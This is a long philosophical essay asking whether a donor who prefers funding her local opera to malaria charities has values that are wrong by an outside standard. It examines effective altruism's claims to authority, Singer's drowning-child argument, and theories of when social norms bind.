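# Can an agent's values be wrong by an outside standard?

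## What is being asked when someone's values are called wrong

To call someone's values wrong is to criticise what they care about for its own sake, not their grasp of the facts or their skill in getting what they want. Critics usually have a standard in mind, which may be the norms that most people around them share or a framework, meaning an organised set of standards for judging what people do and value. One such framework is effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. It covers what the criticism means and whether it can be true of someone who does not accept the standard.

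Suppose a donor gives $5,000 a year to the opera in her town. She has read the evidence, reasons from it without error, and knows that the money would do far more for children at risk of malaria. She still gives to the opera because she loves it and wants her town to have one, and thinking about the children does not change what she wants.

The sums are realistic. *Our Top Charities*, by GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar, estimates that saving a life costs $4,000 with medicine that prevents malaria and $5,500 with mosquito nets. *We should’ve done it in 1955*, by Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income, gives an average of about $5,000 for the two. So the donor's gift is enough to save roughly one child's life a year.

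That number is rough. In a guide last revised in November 2025, GiveWell (2021) explains that its figures are averages over grants from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500, and that they describe past grants, not the next donation. Costs also vary widely between grants. Of two grants for malaria medicine in March 2024, one came out at around $3,500 per life in Borno, Nigeria, and the other at $6,500 in Togo. The cost will probably rise, too. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Otis Reid (2026) notes that more funding lowers what each further dollar achieves, though he expects good opportunities to keep exceeding the available money. He cites a World Health Organization estimate that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, most of them African children under five. None of this changes the donor's situation much, since her gift could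 still save a child every two years if the cost of saving a life doubled.

### Mistakes of means and of ultimate value

Much criticism of how people give to charity has nothing to do with their values. GiveWell (2017) reprints a passage in which the philosopher Peter Singer criticizes the campaign Nothing But Nets for claiming that a $10 net can save a life, so $100 saves ten. Most children who receive a net would have survived without it. Someone who gave because of that claim, and would have given elsewhere had they known better, made a factual mistake that led them to choose poor means. Experts make factual mistakes too. In 2011 GiveWell checked one published estimate of the kind it had been relying on and found that errors had thrown it off by a factor of about 100. A donor misled in this way would change course once the figure was corrected, because they wanted to save lives all along.

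The opera donor could have made a mistake like that. Suppose she supported the opera because she thought it kept local teenagers out of trouble, and it didn't. Evidence would then show that she was failing to achieve her own aim, and nobody would need to question the aim itself. But in the case as described, she wants the opera for its own sake and her money helps keep it open, so she has chosen her means well.

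The donor's aims also fit together. Baker, in *The Varieties of Normativity*, separates procedural standards, which concern whether a person's attitudes agree with one another, from substantive ones, which concern the stance a person takes towards the world. Instrumental rationality is procedural. It requires a person to pursue her aims by suitable means, whatever those aims are. In Baker's example, a person who wants above all to commit murder, and refrains, is irrational by that standard. So if the donor is making a mistake, it must be a substantive one, about what is worth caring about. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can make that kind of mistake.

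In practice, facts and values are harder to separate than this suggests. GiveWell's models contain subjective inputs, such as how much raising a person's income is worth compared with averting a death, and GiveWell accepts that donors with other values may disagree about them. The claim that $5,000 spent on malaria saves about one child is a factual estimate, however uncertain, but saying that the money would "do far more" there presupposes a way of measuring good. The measure here is the impartial good, meaning the good of everyone affected, with each individual's wellbeing counted equally. The donor can accept both claims, and agree that the opera does less good by this measure, but not see why she should use it to decide where to give.

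### Three separate questions

A critic who tells her that her values are wrong runs together matters that are better taken apart:

1. Does what she values conflict with a given standard?
2. By "wrong", does the critic mean anything more than that it conflicts?
3. Does the standard bind her?

The question about conflict is often easy to answer once somebody names the standard. Her gift does badly by the standard of the impartial good, but it may do very well by the norms of civic life in her town, since towns tend to be grateful for gifts to their opera houses. However, a standard for actions need not also be a standard for values. The donor could send her $5,000 to a malaria charity out of a sense of duty and still care only about the opera. That would satisfy a critic of her spending but not a critic of her values. Some standards cover both. As Baker observes, morality forbids both murder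 and the desire to murder, and people who have the desire anyway are still forbidden to act on it.

What the critic means is less obvious. Suppose the critic explains, "All I meant was that your gift does less impartial good than it could." The donor has already agreed to that, so they don't disagree. Most critics would feel that they had conceded part of their point. Perhaps they also meant that impartial good is the right standard, or perhaps they were expressing disapproval and urging her to change rather than describing anything.

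Knowing what critics mean when they call someone's values wrong would not show that an outside standard binds that person. A critic may sincerely mean that she is violating a requirement she ought to obey, even though no such requirement exists. She may also be bound by a requirement that the critic has failed to mention, even if the critic means very little by "wrong".

### Standards with and without authority

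The idea of a binding standard needs some explaining, because in one sense every standard applies to whatever falls under it. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Authoritative Normativity*, illustrate this with a children's club. Lyra, who is seven, has a rule that everyone in her treehouse must wear a hat at all times. A visitor without a hat puts their head in to announce that dinner is ready. The visitor has broken Lyra's rule, even though they don't care about it at all.

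Lyra's rule exists and has definite content, and a claim that someone has violated it can be true or false. But it seems to lack authority. A standard has authority if it settles what an agent really ought to do, and not only what the standard itself requires. Standards without authority are also plentiful. On the view that McPherson and Plunkett favour, a norm exists for practically any describable pattern of behaviour, including winking every thirty seconds for the next week and chewing gum while reading the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. If they are right, every value anyone has violates some standard. For example, one standard forbids caring about opera, and another forbids caring about anything else. The donor therefore learns nothing about what to do from the fact that her value conflicts with some standard. Her critic needs to show that the standard in question has the authority that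 Lyra's rule seems to lack.

McPherson and Plunkett use a second case to try to show what that difference would be. Someone concludes that morality requires them to stay and help, while self-interest favours taking the money and running. Torn, they ask what they ought to do, given all this. Repeating what morality and self-interest each require would not help, since they already know that. They seem to be asking about a standard that would decide between the two. Baker explains the same contrast using the idea of a mistake. A person can ignore or deliberately break the rules of chess, an old code of honour or the criteria of a beauty pageant without making a mistake, but ignoring a standard with authority would be one. Baker's candidates for such standards include morality, prudence and the standards of good reasoning, though he adds that theorists disagree about which of these have authority.

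Perhaps a standard has authority over people when it applies to them regardless of what they want. Immanuel Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell a person what to do if they want a certain thing, from categorical imperatives, which apply whatever the person wants. Moral requirements seem to be categorical, since someone with no interest in honesty still has a duty not to steal.

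Philippa Foot showed in 1972 that this cannot be the explanation, because etiquette also applies to people whatever they want. In Baker's example, some people think it impolite to bring up the immorality of eating meat in front of the Thanksgiving turkey. If they are right about the etiquette, a guest who does it is impolite even if the guest thinks manners are nonsense. Yet few people think that etiquette alone settles what anyone really ought to do. Lyra's hat rule also applies to people whatever they want, and it binds the visitor even less. Foot's point removes one quick argument that morality has authority, though it does not show that morality lacks it. Effective altruism or common decency may well apply to the opera donor whether or not she cares, but the hat rule applies in the same way, so this is not enough to make the case against her.

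A norm may not even need to be unconditional to have authority. McPherson and Plunkett see nothing incoherent in the view, broadly in the tradition of David Hume, that the basic authoritative norms are all hypothetical imperatives. On this view, what people really ought to do depends, at the most basic level, on what they want.

Other attempts to define authority have similar problems. One proposal is that what people ought, with authority, to do is what they ought to do "all things considered". But someone can consider all the facts, including the moral ones, and still ask what Lyra's rules permit given those facts. The word "ought" does not help much either. On the linguist Angelika Kratzer's influential account, the context of a conversation supplies a ranking of possible situations, and an "ought" sentence is true or false relative to that ranking. So when people are plainly talking about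 Lyra's club, "One ought always to wear a hat in the treehouse" is true. Adding "really and truly" gives a listener the general idea but doesn't explain it. Baker concedes this about his own way of introducing the distinction, as do McPherson and Plunkett about theirs, and some philosophers suspect that the distinction makes no sense.

### Reasons, and the positions in dispute

Much of the debate about authority is about reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or wanting something, whether or not it moves the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) contrasts it with a motivating reason, which answers the question "why did she do it?" The donor's motivating reason is that she loves opera. Her critic has to show that the danger to the children is a strong enough normative reason for her to give elsewhere, even though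 it doesn't move her.

The encyclopedia's authors describe a tension that has driven much of moral philosophy since the 1940s. Three claims look plausible separately and cannot all be true:

- Some actions are morally wrong for anyone, whatever that person wants.
- If an action is morally wrong for someone, that person has a reason not to do it.
- A person has a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire of theirs.

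Their example is Hitler's order of genocide, supposing that it served some of his desires and frustrated none. If reasons depend on desires, he had no reason not to give the order. If an act is also wrong only when the agent has a reason not to do it, the order was not wrong for him. Yet almost everyone is certain that it was wrong. The opera donor raises the same problem in a milder form, though there is much less agreement that she does anything wrong.

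Philippa Foot argued in 1972 that an act can be morally wrong even if the agent has no reason to avoid it. Moral relativists such as Gilbert Harman hold that moral duties vary with the people who have them. Bernard Williams held that all reasons are internal, meaning that an agent has a reason only if sound deliberation from their present motivations could lead them to act on it. Michael Smith ties reasons to what people would want if they were fully informed and had resolved the conflicts among their desires, and he expects that everyone would then want the same things. Constitutivists hold that some requirements bind every agent because they are part of what it is to act.

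Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. A realist can therefore hold that the donor's values are wrong even if no amount of reflection would change them, though whether that gives her a reason to change is a separate question. Expressivists hold that moral judgments primarily express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts, so a critic who calls the donor's values wrong is mainly taking a stand against them. Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce think the critic is trying to state a fact that has authority over the donor whatever she wants, but that there are no such facts.

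## Whether effective altruism claims authority over people who do not share its aims

Suppose a critic tells the opera donor that her values are mistaken by the standards of effective altruism. How serious that criticism is depends on how much authority effective altruists claim for their framework, and they disagree about this. Some describe an optional project, while others describe a duty that falls on anyone with money to spare, including people who would rather spend it on opera.

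### An optional project or a duty

Peter Singer wrote in 2015 that effective altruism is based on a simple idea, that "we should do the most good we can", and that even a minimally acceptable ethical life involves using a substantial part of one's spare resources to make the world better. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, prefers a definition he calls "non-normative", because it makes no claim about what anyone ought to do. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019) defines effective altruism as two projects. The first is to work out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and the second is to use the findings to try to improve the world.

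In *Effective Altruism*, Pummer and MacAskill (2019) therefore call it a category mistake to equate effective altruism with utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce more wellbeing. Utilitarianism is a claim about right and wrong, whereas effective altruism is a project. On this view the donor makes no mistake by staying out of it, just as a person who never takes up astronomy makes no errors in astronomy. She could also join in with part of her money, since Pummer and MacAskill allow someone to pursue the project while believing that things other than wellbeing are good.

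MacAskill's definition includes a view of the good, which he describes as tentatively impartial and welfarist. Welfarism is the view that only wellbeing is good for its own sake, so art has value only for what it does for people. MacAskill thinks the movement is unlikely to take up art as an end in itself in the foreseeable future. But he treats welfarism as a working assumption, which members would revise if they became convinced that the best way to do good involved something else. They can therefore leave opera out of their aims without having shown that a donor is wrong to love it.

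MacAskill's reasons for leaving duties out of the definition are mostly about building a movement. He compares his task to engineering because he wants a concept that people with many moral views can use. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% opposed including a duty to sacrifice in the definition and 12.5% favoured it, while 70% opposed making the definition normative and 20% favoured it. They were less united on welfarism and impartiality, with 52.5% for including them and 25% against. MacAskill also reports that the founders of Giving What We Can tried presenting their pledge both as an obligation and as an opportunity, and that the opportunity persuaded far more people. None of this is evidence about whether the donor has a duty. People may respond better when giving is presented as an opportunity even if they are obliged to give.

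In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members of the effective altruism movement, 56.5% saw effective altruism more as a duty or obligation and 37.7% more as an opportunity. In 2015 only 21% chose obligation, but 42% chose "both", an answer that the 2017 survey did not offer, so opinion may not have changed much. Anyone who wanted to could answer, and MacAskill treats the figures as suggestive. The figures are also old, and Ballan's summary of findings from the 2024 survey, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, covers causes rather than the split between duty and opportunity.

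Later definitions have not settled the question. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, quotes an official one that still describes a project of finding the best ways to help others and putting them into practice. He argues that everyone should share the project's basic values, but does not say that anyone is obliged to join. In his view, a person who chooses the worse of two good gifts makes, in a sense, "a practical mistake". He thinks other people generally have no standing to criticise her, though some gifts may be wasteful enough to deserve criticism.

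The blogger ozymandias (2025), in *Welfarist, Maximizing Consequentialism (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, defines effective altruism as the moral outlook that actions should be judged mainly by their effects on wellbeing, and that those effects should be as good as possible. This definition makes very little claim on outsiders, even though it contains a good deal of moral theory and sounds much more demanding than MacAskill's project. Ozymandias tells readers, "I'm not going to reason you out of your moral system", and hopes only that people with other values will find the movement's research useful when they have $100 to spare.

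### Whether the movement could stop judging values

If effective altruists claim no authority over other people's values, perhaps they should help everyone to promote whatever they care about. Berg (2018), in *Effective Altruism*, argues that they could not do this and remain a distinct movement. She calls a gift overall-effective if it does well at promoting the impartial good, and value-effective if it does well at promoting whatever the giver values. She then describes a series of donors:

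- Anne values reproductive rights, and funds effective care for very poor women in the developing world.
- Beatriz has the same concern for American women, and funds effective work in the United States.
- Chuck lives in a wealthy community with good health care. He supports his sister's organisation, which is making that care slightly better.
- Dahlia wants the people around her to suffer, so she pays organisations to keep reproductive care out of reach.

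Anne, Beatriz and Chuck are all value-effective. A movement that only helps people promote their own values can still turn Dahlia away, because she is not an altruist, but it has no grounds for turning Chuck away. Anyone who objects that his money would do far more good elsewhere is appealing to the impartial good again. Apart from excluding malice, such a movement can offer only the commonsense advice that people should choose effective means to their ends. That advice would help a fifth donor, Evelyn, who hears an upsetting news story and writes a cheque to whichever group happened to send her a flyer.

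Berg thinks that effective altruists would give up a single objective standard for judging gifts if they made value-effectiveness the test. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, has criticised David Geffen's donations to the Lincoln Center and the Museum of Modern Art because the money could have done much more good elsewhere. Under a value-effectiveness test, Geffen would deserve praise if the gifts reflected his values. The same is true of the opera donor, who has less money to give.

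However, Berg explicitly leaves open whether the movement's standard is the right one. She also grants that value-effectiveness is objective in a sense, since there are facts about whether a gift promotes what the giver values. She considers the impartial good more objective because everyone faces the same test whatever they value. But everyone who enters Lyra's treehouse also faces the same test, so a shared test isn't enough to give a standard authority over people who don't share its aims.

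Some effective altruists have argued online that the movement should be strictly neutral about values, because people who share a commitment to evidence and careful reasoning can be allies whatever their goals. Opponents reply that this leaves out the altruism, and that "Effective Nazism" could not be a branch of the movement however good its methods were. MacAskill similarly argues that the movement needs some restriction on values, because otherwise white supremacists would count as effective altruists. But the restriction that keeps out Nazis and Dahlia doesn't count against the opera donor, who wishes nobody harm and wants her neighbours to have something she thinks is wonderful.

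Effective altruism's welcome of many moral views is in tension with its criticism of the gifts that people make because of those views. In *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, Lim thinks that effective altruists should limit the criticism. Singer has described personal attachments as "misguided grounds for giving", and both he and MacAskill compare the cost of training a guide dog with the much lower cost of preventing blindness from trachoma, an eye infection. Lim points out that a donor to guide dogs may want a society that includes blind people fairly, which is a different goal from preventing as much blindness as possible. Critics should therefore say that wellbeing is one value we ought to promote, and that treating trachoma promotes it better. The donor can agree and still pay for guide dogs, because she disagrees about which values matter most.

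In *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, Berkey argues that the movement should keep criticising how people give, even if that makes it somewhat less welcoming. Effective altruists criticise people who give to their local opera house and well-off people who give nothing. Without unconditional obligations to help, he argues, they have no grounds for criticising someone who really does prefer the opera. He would have the movement hold that everyone's interests matter equally and that well-off people must therefore make some significant sacrifice, though members could still disagree about how much. He adds that it is hard to imagine a committed member of the civil rights movement who thought that supporting its values was morally optional.

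I think Berkey is right that the critics' case requires the donor to have an obligation, but that doesn't show that the donor has one. To show this, the critics need an argument that doesn't start from their own commitments.

### Singer's argument from the drowning child

Singer had offered such an argument long before the movement existed. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into destitute refugees, and India was short of the money to keep them alive. Australia was among the more generous countries per head, and its aid came to less than a twelfth of the cost of Sydney's new opera house. His argument runs roughly as follows:

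1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought, morally, to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving away money that they now spend on things of much less moral importance.
4. So they ought, morally, to give that money away.

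Singer does not defend the claim that such suffering is bad. He expects most people to accept it, for one reason or another, and tells those who disagree that they "need read no further".

Singer's argument depends mainly on the principle that we ought to prevent something bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything of "comparable moral importance". By this he means without causing anything else comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable moral good. He also offers a weaker version, which he thinks is enough for his purposes. Under this version, we ought to prevent something *very* bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant next to a child's death.

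Both versions apply regardless of distance and of whether other people could help, and Singer argues that neither should matter. My obligation to help a child in the pond is no weaker when other people are standing around doing nothing. He also considers someone who reasons that he need give only £5 because £5 from everybody in his position would be enough. That would follow if everybody else were giving £5, but they aren't.

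Peter Singer's argument implies that much of what we call charity is duty, and that it is wrong to buy new clothes just to look well dressed when the money could keep someone from starving. A study guide, *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'*, describes most people in affluent societies as making, on his view, "a terrible moral mistake." The stronger version of his principle may require people to give until giving more would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it would prevent.

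The opera donor can easily accept that deaths from malaria are bad, since loving opera doesn't commit her to denying it. The weaker principle may not require her to redirect her gift, because if an opera house makes a town better in some morally significant way, she would be sacrificing something that counts. It is harder for her to justify the gift under the stronger principle, because she would have to claim that what $5,000 adds to the opera is comparable in moral importance to a child's life.

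Suppose she is walking to the opera house with this year's gift in cash, and she can save a drowning child only by letting the money float away. If she agrees that she must save the child, Singer can ask why a child in Nigeria is different. Her critic then doesn't need an outside standard, because her giving conflicts with something she already believes. This is why the argument works so well on most people.

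But she might sincerely think that she may keep the money. Most of us would find that appalling, but Singer still couldn't use the example to persuade her. He concedes that his opening premise is similarly difficult, "perhaps impossible", to defend against people with eccentric views. This limits whom he can persuade, but he doesn't think the truth of his conclusion depends on how people in fact judge. He can therefore hold that the donor acts wrongly whether or not she accepts his argument, but then he needs some ground for the principle besides her agreement.

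A donor who *would* save the child in front of her can also deny that the cases are alike. The philosopher Theron Pummer tries to answer her in *The Rules of Rescue* (2023). *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, by Sinclair, sets out his argument and disputes it. In one of Pummer's examples, a hiker learns from a digital map that a boulder is rolling towards a stranger, and can pay by phone to have a bulldozer block it. It seems to make no difference whether the stranger is 10 feet or 1,000 miles away. Pummer argues that threats to life give us reasons that tend to create duties wherever the threatened people are, that these reasons add up, and that the helper's sacrifice, autonomy and personal ties do not cancel all of them. He concludes that many of us must spend at least 10% of our time and money helping others, and that anyone who does only this minimum must do it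 as cost-effectively as possible. On this view, if the donor first gives enough to effective charities, she may be free to send the next $5,000 to the opera.

Sinclair agrees that distance does not matter in itself. He suggests that what matters is whether someone has registered and engaged with a particular person's plight, as the hiker has. He imagines a cyclist who has warned the authorities for years about a faulty school gate beside a river. One day a five-year-old slips through it, and the cyclist rides past without noticing. The cyclist does not wrong the child as he would by watching the child drown, and Sinclair thinks that people who know in general about global poverty are usually more like the cyclist. I am not sure this helps the opera donor much. The cyclist doesn't know that a child is in danger that day, whereas she knows that this year's gift would be enough to save roughly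 one child. Still, she has no particular child in view. Sinclair allows that failing to give might be a different kind of wrong, and that inattention can be wrongful too, as when a parent forgets a child in the bath.

### The weaker claim about those who give anyway

Some effective altruists grant, at least for the sake of argument, that people may keep their money, and claim only that those who give ought to give effectively. In *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), Pummer argues against the common assumption that if it is up to you whether to give, it is also up to you where. He cites the example of $40,000 that could either train one guide dog in the United States or help two thousand blind people. On his view, it can be wrong to choose the much less effective charity even if giving nothing would not have been wrong.

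In *Effective altruism for everyone*, Horton and Pummer (2017) defend the idea that giving ineffectively can be wrong even when giving nothing is permissible. This sounds odd, since the person who gives ineffectively does more good than the person who keeps the money. They support it with rescue cases. Suppose that I can save one stranger or five, and that I would lose an arm either way. Perhaps I may refuse to save anyone. But if I am willing to lose the arm, it seems wrong to save the one instead of the five, because saving the five would require no further sacrifice.

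The argument depends on the two gifts requiring an equal sacrifice, which isn't true for the opera donor. Berkey points out that if a person may keep money for a project she cares about, such as improving her golf game, she may also give it to a charity she cares about, because giving up that charity is a sacrifice for her too. Pummer accepts that the considerations which permit people not to give will often permit them to give less effectively. His principle therefore applies to Evelyn, assuming she would have been just as happy to give to a better group, but not to someone who loves the opera and has no comparable attachment to malaria charities.

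Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, objects to the way the argument is set up. He thinks Horton and Pummer treat doing the most good as the default, and permission to do less as an exception justified mainly by the sacrifice that doing the most good would require. He calls this "half-hearted non-consequentialism". Someone who rejects the default need not accept that the donor needs an excuse for doing less.

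### Integrity, and doubts about "the most good"

Bernard Williams raised a deeper worry about maximising in 1973. In one example, a chemist named George opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them, which would otherwise go to someone more zealous. A utilitarian may have to tell George to take the job. Williams thought it absurd to expect people to set aside the commitments their lives are built on whenever a utilitarian calculation favours something else. He considered this an attack on a person's integrity, meaning the connection between their actions and what they care about most deeply. His claim that all reasons are internal is a separate argument. The opera may be such a commitment for the donor, but her critic wants her to treat it as an inefficient use of $5,000.

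Effective altruism, as Chappell describes it, may be one project among many in a well-rounded life, so people can keep their other commitments. Pummer and MacAskill compare being an effective altruist to being a fast runner, who may sometimes run slowly. MacAskill cites integrity, and the wish to give something to charities "dear to one's heart", as reasons for keeping conditional duties out of his definition. This view answers Williams, but only by giving up any general objection to the opera gift. Singer can't give the same answer, because he accepts that, in present conditions, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering. He says that if this conflicts with our ordinary standards, the conflict counts against those standards.

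Williams's objection counts against requiring people to abandon their commitments whenever they could do more good, but most of us would not accept devotion to the opera as a reason for leaving a child to drown in the pond. If so, integrity is compatible with some duty to help, perhaps a modest one like the one Berkey has in mind.

The philosopher Alice Crary (2021), in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, objects to the whole framework, not only to how much it asks. She argues that talk of doing the "most good" is confused. If she is right, the case against the opera donor fails before any question of duty arises, because there is no coherent ranking on which the donor's gift does badly. Crary also argues that the movement has succeeded mainly because it is compatible with political and economic institutions that cause some of the harms it tries to relieve. She calls it a case of "moral corruption",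 while granting that many members are sincere. She reports that in animal advocacy, ratings groups guided by effective altruism direct money to organisations they consider effective, and others have to change their missions to fit the metrics or lose funding.

Some philosophers doubt that anything is simply good, as opposed to good for someone, a doubt Pummer and MacAskill associate with Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. They reply that effective altruists need only the idea of benefiting others, which any minimally plausible moral theory can accept. They grant that some benefits may be too different to rank against each other, but doubt that most are. That seems enough for the donor's case. We can judge that a child gains more from surviving malaria than an operagoer gains from a better performance, even if it is hard to say exactly how much an opera season is worth to its audience.

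Critics, including Crary in work with Carol J. Adams and Lori Gruen, charge that effective altruists cannot recognise the need for systemic change. Chappell replies that if the evidence suggests working for systemic change would do more good, effective altruists should support it, and if it doesn't, the critics have no basis for calling it the better option. This reply works against critics who share effective altruists' aims but think they pursue them badly. It is less convincing against Crary, because "better" here means better in expected results, and she rejects that way of ranking options. Her complaint about animal charities is partly factual, and she could be right about it even if the movement's principles are true.

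### What an error "by effective altruism's lights" amounts to

If the critic has MacAskill's project in mind, he is saying that the $5,000 would do more impartial good elsewhere, which the donor has accepted from the start. If he means that she is wasting a sacrifice she was going to make anyway, he is wrong about her, because redirecting the money would mean giving up something she loves. Chappell's "practical mistake" goes further, since it implies that she has more reason to make the other gift. Pummer and MacAskill find it hard to deny that everyone has more reason to benefit others more, other things being equal. But other things are not equal for someone with a reason to support her opera house, and Pummer and MacAskill do not insist on a particular weight for reasons to benefit others.

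Only a critic who follows Singer or Berkey tells her that she is doing wrong. His charge applies even to people who want no part of effective altruism, because it rests on a moral principle and not on membership in the movement. The principle also concerns what she does with her money, so she could obey it every year while resenting every cheque and still caring more about the opera than about the children.

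Even then, the donor might ask whether she ought to do what morality requires, and many effective altruists would find that awkward to answer. In *Should Effective Altruists be Valuists instead of utilitarians?*, Greenberg and Ace observe that many in the movement deny that there are objective moral truths but still say people "should" maximise happiness, and they ask what that "should" could mean. They find the several answers philosophers have offered weak, and few of the members Greenberg talked to had a clear one. A member in that position can still tell the donor that he cares about different things and try to win her over. If he also wants to call her values wrong, he needs to explain what he means beyond the fact that they differ from his.

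## Whether widely shared norms bind those who reject them

A critic could tell the opera donor, without appealing to effective altruism, that almost everyone thinks a dying child matters more than an opera season, and that her values are wrong because they depart from what decent people accept. To show that her values are wrong and not just unpopular, he needs to explain how other people's acceptance of a norm could bind someone who rejects it.

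### What a group accepts and what is right

In *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, Laura Valentini (2024) defines a social norm as a proposition about what people ought to do, or may do, that enough people in a given setting publicly accept. On her account, people accept a norm when they believe it and are firmly committed to its serving as a general standard of behaviour. Without the belief, the norm would be an illusion. If everyone in Britain queued for the bus only because they wrongly thought others believed in queueing, nobody would sincerely blame a queue-jumper. Many people wish everyone would pollute less, but their wish has not produced a norm because it lacks the firm commitment.

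A norm in this sense can be terrible. Valentini distinguishes norms from valid moral principles, which people ought to accept whether or not they do. In a slave society, people publicly accept the rules of slavery, but those rules are not morally valid.

On the simplest view, a group's norms bind its members because the group holds them, and nothing else makes an action right or wrong. Testini (2025), in *When in Rome…*, uses the name "brute conventionalism" for the view that people always ought to do what the local norms dictate. This view easily explains why visitors should take off their shoes in a Hindu temple but not in every other building, and it needs no moral facts beyond facts about what people accept.

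Reformers pose a problem for the view that a society's norms determine what is right. Consider the first person in a slave society to say that slavery is wrong. If her society's norms settle the matter, and they permit slavery, then she is mistaken by definition, and so is every other early opponent of slavery. Her first converts have been persuaded of something false. If she wins over enough of her neighbours, she becomes right, although nothing about slavery has changed except the number of people who object to it.

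A defender of the simple view might reply that the reformer can appeal to other norms her society accepts, such as a religious teaching that all people are equal before God, but this helps her only if her neighbours hold such a norm and rank it above the owners' rights. In a consistently cruel society, she would have no such norm to appeal to. The defender could also look to a larger group, perhaps all of humanity, but a majority of humanity could accept slavery too. He would also need a reason for choosing one group over another. The opera donor belongs to a town, a country and probably a circle of opera lovers, and these groups may well disagree about her gift. A relativist about moral language might say that the reformer means something different by "wrong" than her neighbours do, but their norms would still bind her if the simple view were true.

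### Three accounts of when a norm binds

One way to avoid the problem is to deny that norms ever bind in their own right. On what Valentini calls the deflationary view, norms matter only because they change the facts to which ordinary moral principles apply. Once everyone drives on the right, driving on the left is wrong only because it endangers people. No ordinary moral principle supports slavery, so the reformer has no duty to follow norms that do.

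Valentini thinks this leaves something out. She would feel obliged to take off her shoes in a Hindu temple even if they had never touched the street. In another of her examples, a camper goes out for the day and leaves a cooking pot outside his tent. A stranger cooks lunch in it, washes it and puts it back. The stranger has done no damage, but he seems to have wronged the owner by not asking. If property rights are conventional, as Valentini thinks plausible, the wrong is hard to explain unless the convention itself has some moral force.

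Her explanation is that people ought to respect one another's commitments, and a norm is partly made of commitments. A person who jumps the queue disregards something the people in it are committed to. The obligation to respect their commitment holds only if the commitment is authentic, morally permissible and not too burdensome for others to respect. A commitment is authentic if people would not feel alienated from it on reflection, and this excludes norms that rest on coercion or brainwashing. Even when these conditions are met, other considerations can outweigh the obligation.

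Queueing passes this test easily. The British seem sincerely committed to it, it harms nobody, and waiting takes only a few minutes. Someone rushing an injured friend to hospital may still skip the queue. Slavery fails because it is impermissible, however sincerely the owners believe in it, so their commitment creates no obligation.

But "permissible" here can't mean "permitted by the group's norms", or the reformer would be mistaken again. Valentini relies on principles she expects her readers to accept, such as treating people as free and equal, and leaves the source of their validity to metaethics. Her account therefore gives shared norms force, but only within limits set by some other standard. The reformer is right because of that standard, regardless of how many people disagree with her.

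According to Testini, David Owens thinks in *Bound by Convention* (2022) that people have an interest in being bound by certain norms, apart from whatever else the norms achieve. A daughter benefits from her father's help, which a loving father would give without being obliged to. But she may also need it to be "a point of loyalty" between them that he is *obliged* to help. On Owens's view, a norm binds when it serves an interest of this kind. It must also be a social norm, because rules that a family made up for itself would lack the richness and stability of an established practice.

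Queueing probably passes Owens's test too, if strangers at a bus stop are better off owing each other their turns than just happening to take them. Slavery presumably fails, since it is hard to see what interest anyone could have in being bound to obey an owner. Testini raises the harder case of honour cultures, whose norms require or at least permit violence in answer to an insult. These norms have often been stable, they can deter aggressors, and they give people an identity, so people seem to have an interest in being bound by them. Owens says the duelling code serves no values of any sort. Testini finds this puzzling, because the Irish code of 1777 plainly served honour and was meant to limit the harm. He thinks Owens probably has to add that a binding norm must also do some ordinary good. If so, Owens too must judge norms by something other than whether people accept them.

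Valentini objects instead that a fact about what would be good for people doesn't by itself create a duty. Testini develops this objection with two tourists who keep their shoes on in a temple. One means to follow the local customs but gets them wrong, while the other has no intention of following them. If Owens has shown only that people may take on the obligation, the tourist who took it on has broken it, and the one who refused it has not. The well-meaning tourist would then be more blameworthy, which seems backwards. Owens could reply that visitors aren't obliged to follow local customs, and Testini grants that a moral theory may revise our intuitions. But that reply would be awkward for Owens, who also says that people can be subject to family norms they never chose.

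In *The Authority of Formality* (2018), Jack Woods focuses on whether a standard is "in force" in a group, meaning that its members are disposed to treat anyone who breaks it as liable to sanction and to regard that liability as serious. The sanction may be as mild as pointing out the breach. Woods contrasts etiquette with "schmetiquette", an invented code that governs the same behavior but gives slightly different instructions. Someone accused of breaking schmetiquette can answer that it means nothing to her, but as Foot's point about etiquette implies, that does not answer a charge of rudeness.

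This would explain why etiquette seems to matter more than Lyra's hat rule, which isn't in force for a visitor who doesn't belong to her club. It also implies that a community has some reason to be polite if it wants to avoid liability to blame for rudeness. A member has a similar reason if she is related to the community in the right way, which depends on what reasons are. If they come from desires, she may need to share the desire to avoid blame, and if they come from values, her membership might be enough. Woods accepts that individuals who disagree with their community might have no such reason. He counts most gangsters as members of the wider community, whose laws apply to them, but he thinks those laws would presumably not be important for them if enough of them lived independently of it.

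A queue-jumper in Britain is therefore liable to criticism whatever he thinks of queues, and he probably has some reason to wait. Woods accepts that Rosa Parks was also liable to criticism when she refused to sit at the back of a segregated bus, since the norm she broke was presumably in force. But he denies that she was *worthy* of criticism. She had overwhelming reason to break the norm, and anyone who criticised her for it would have been doing something seriously immoral. Likewise, an opponent of slavery would be right to break the norms of a society that accepted it.

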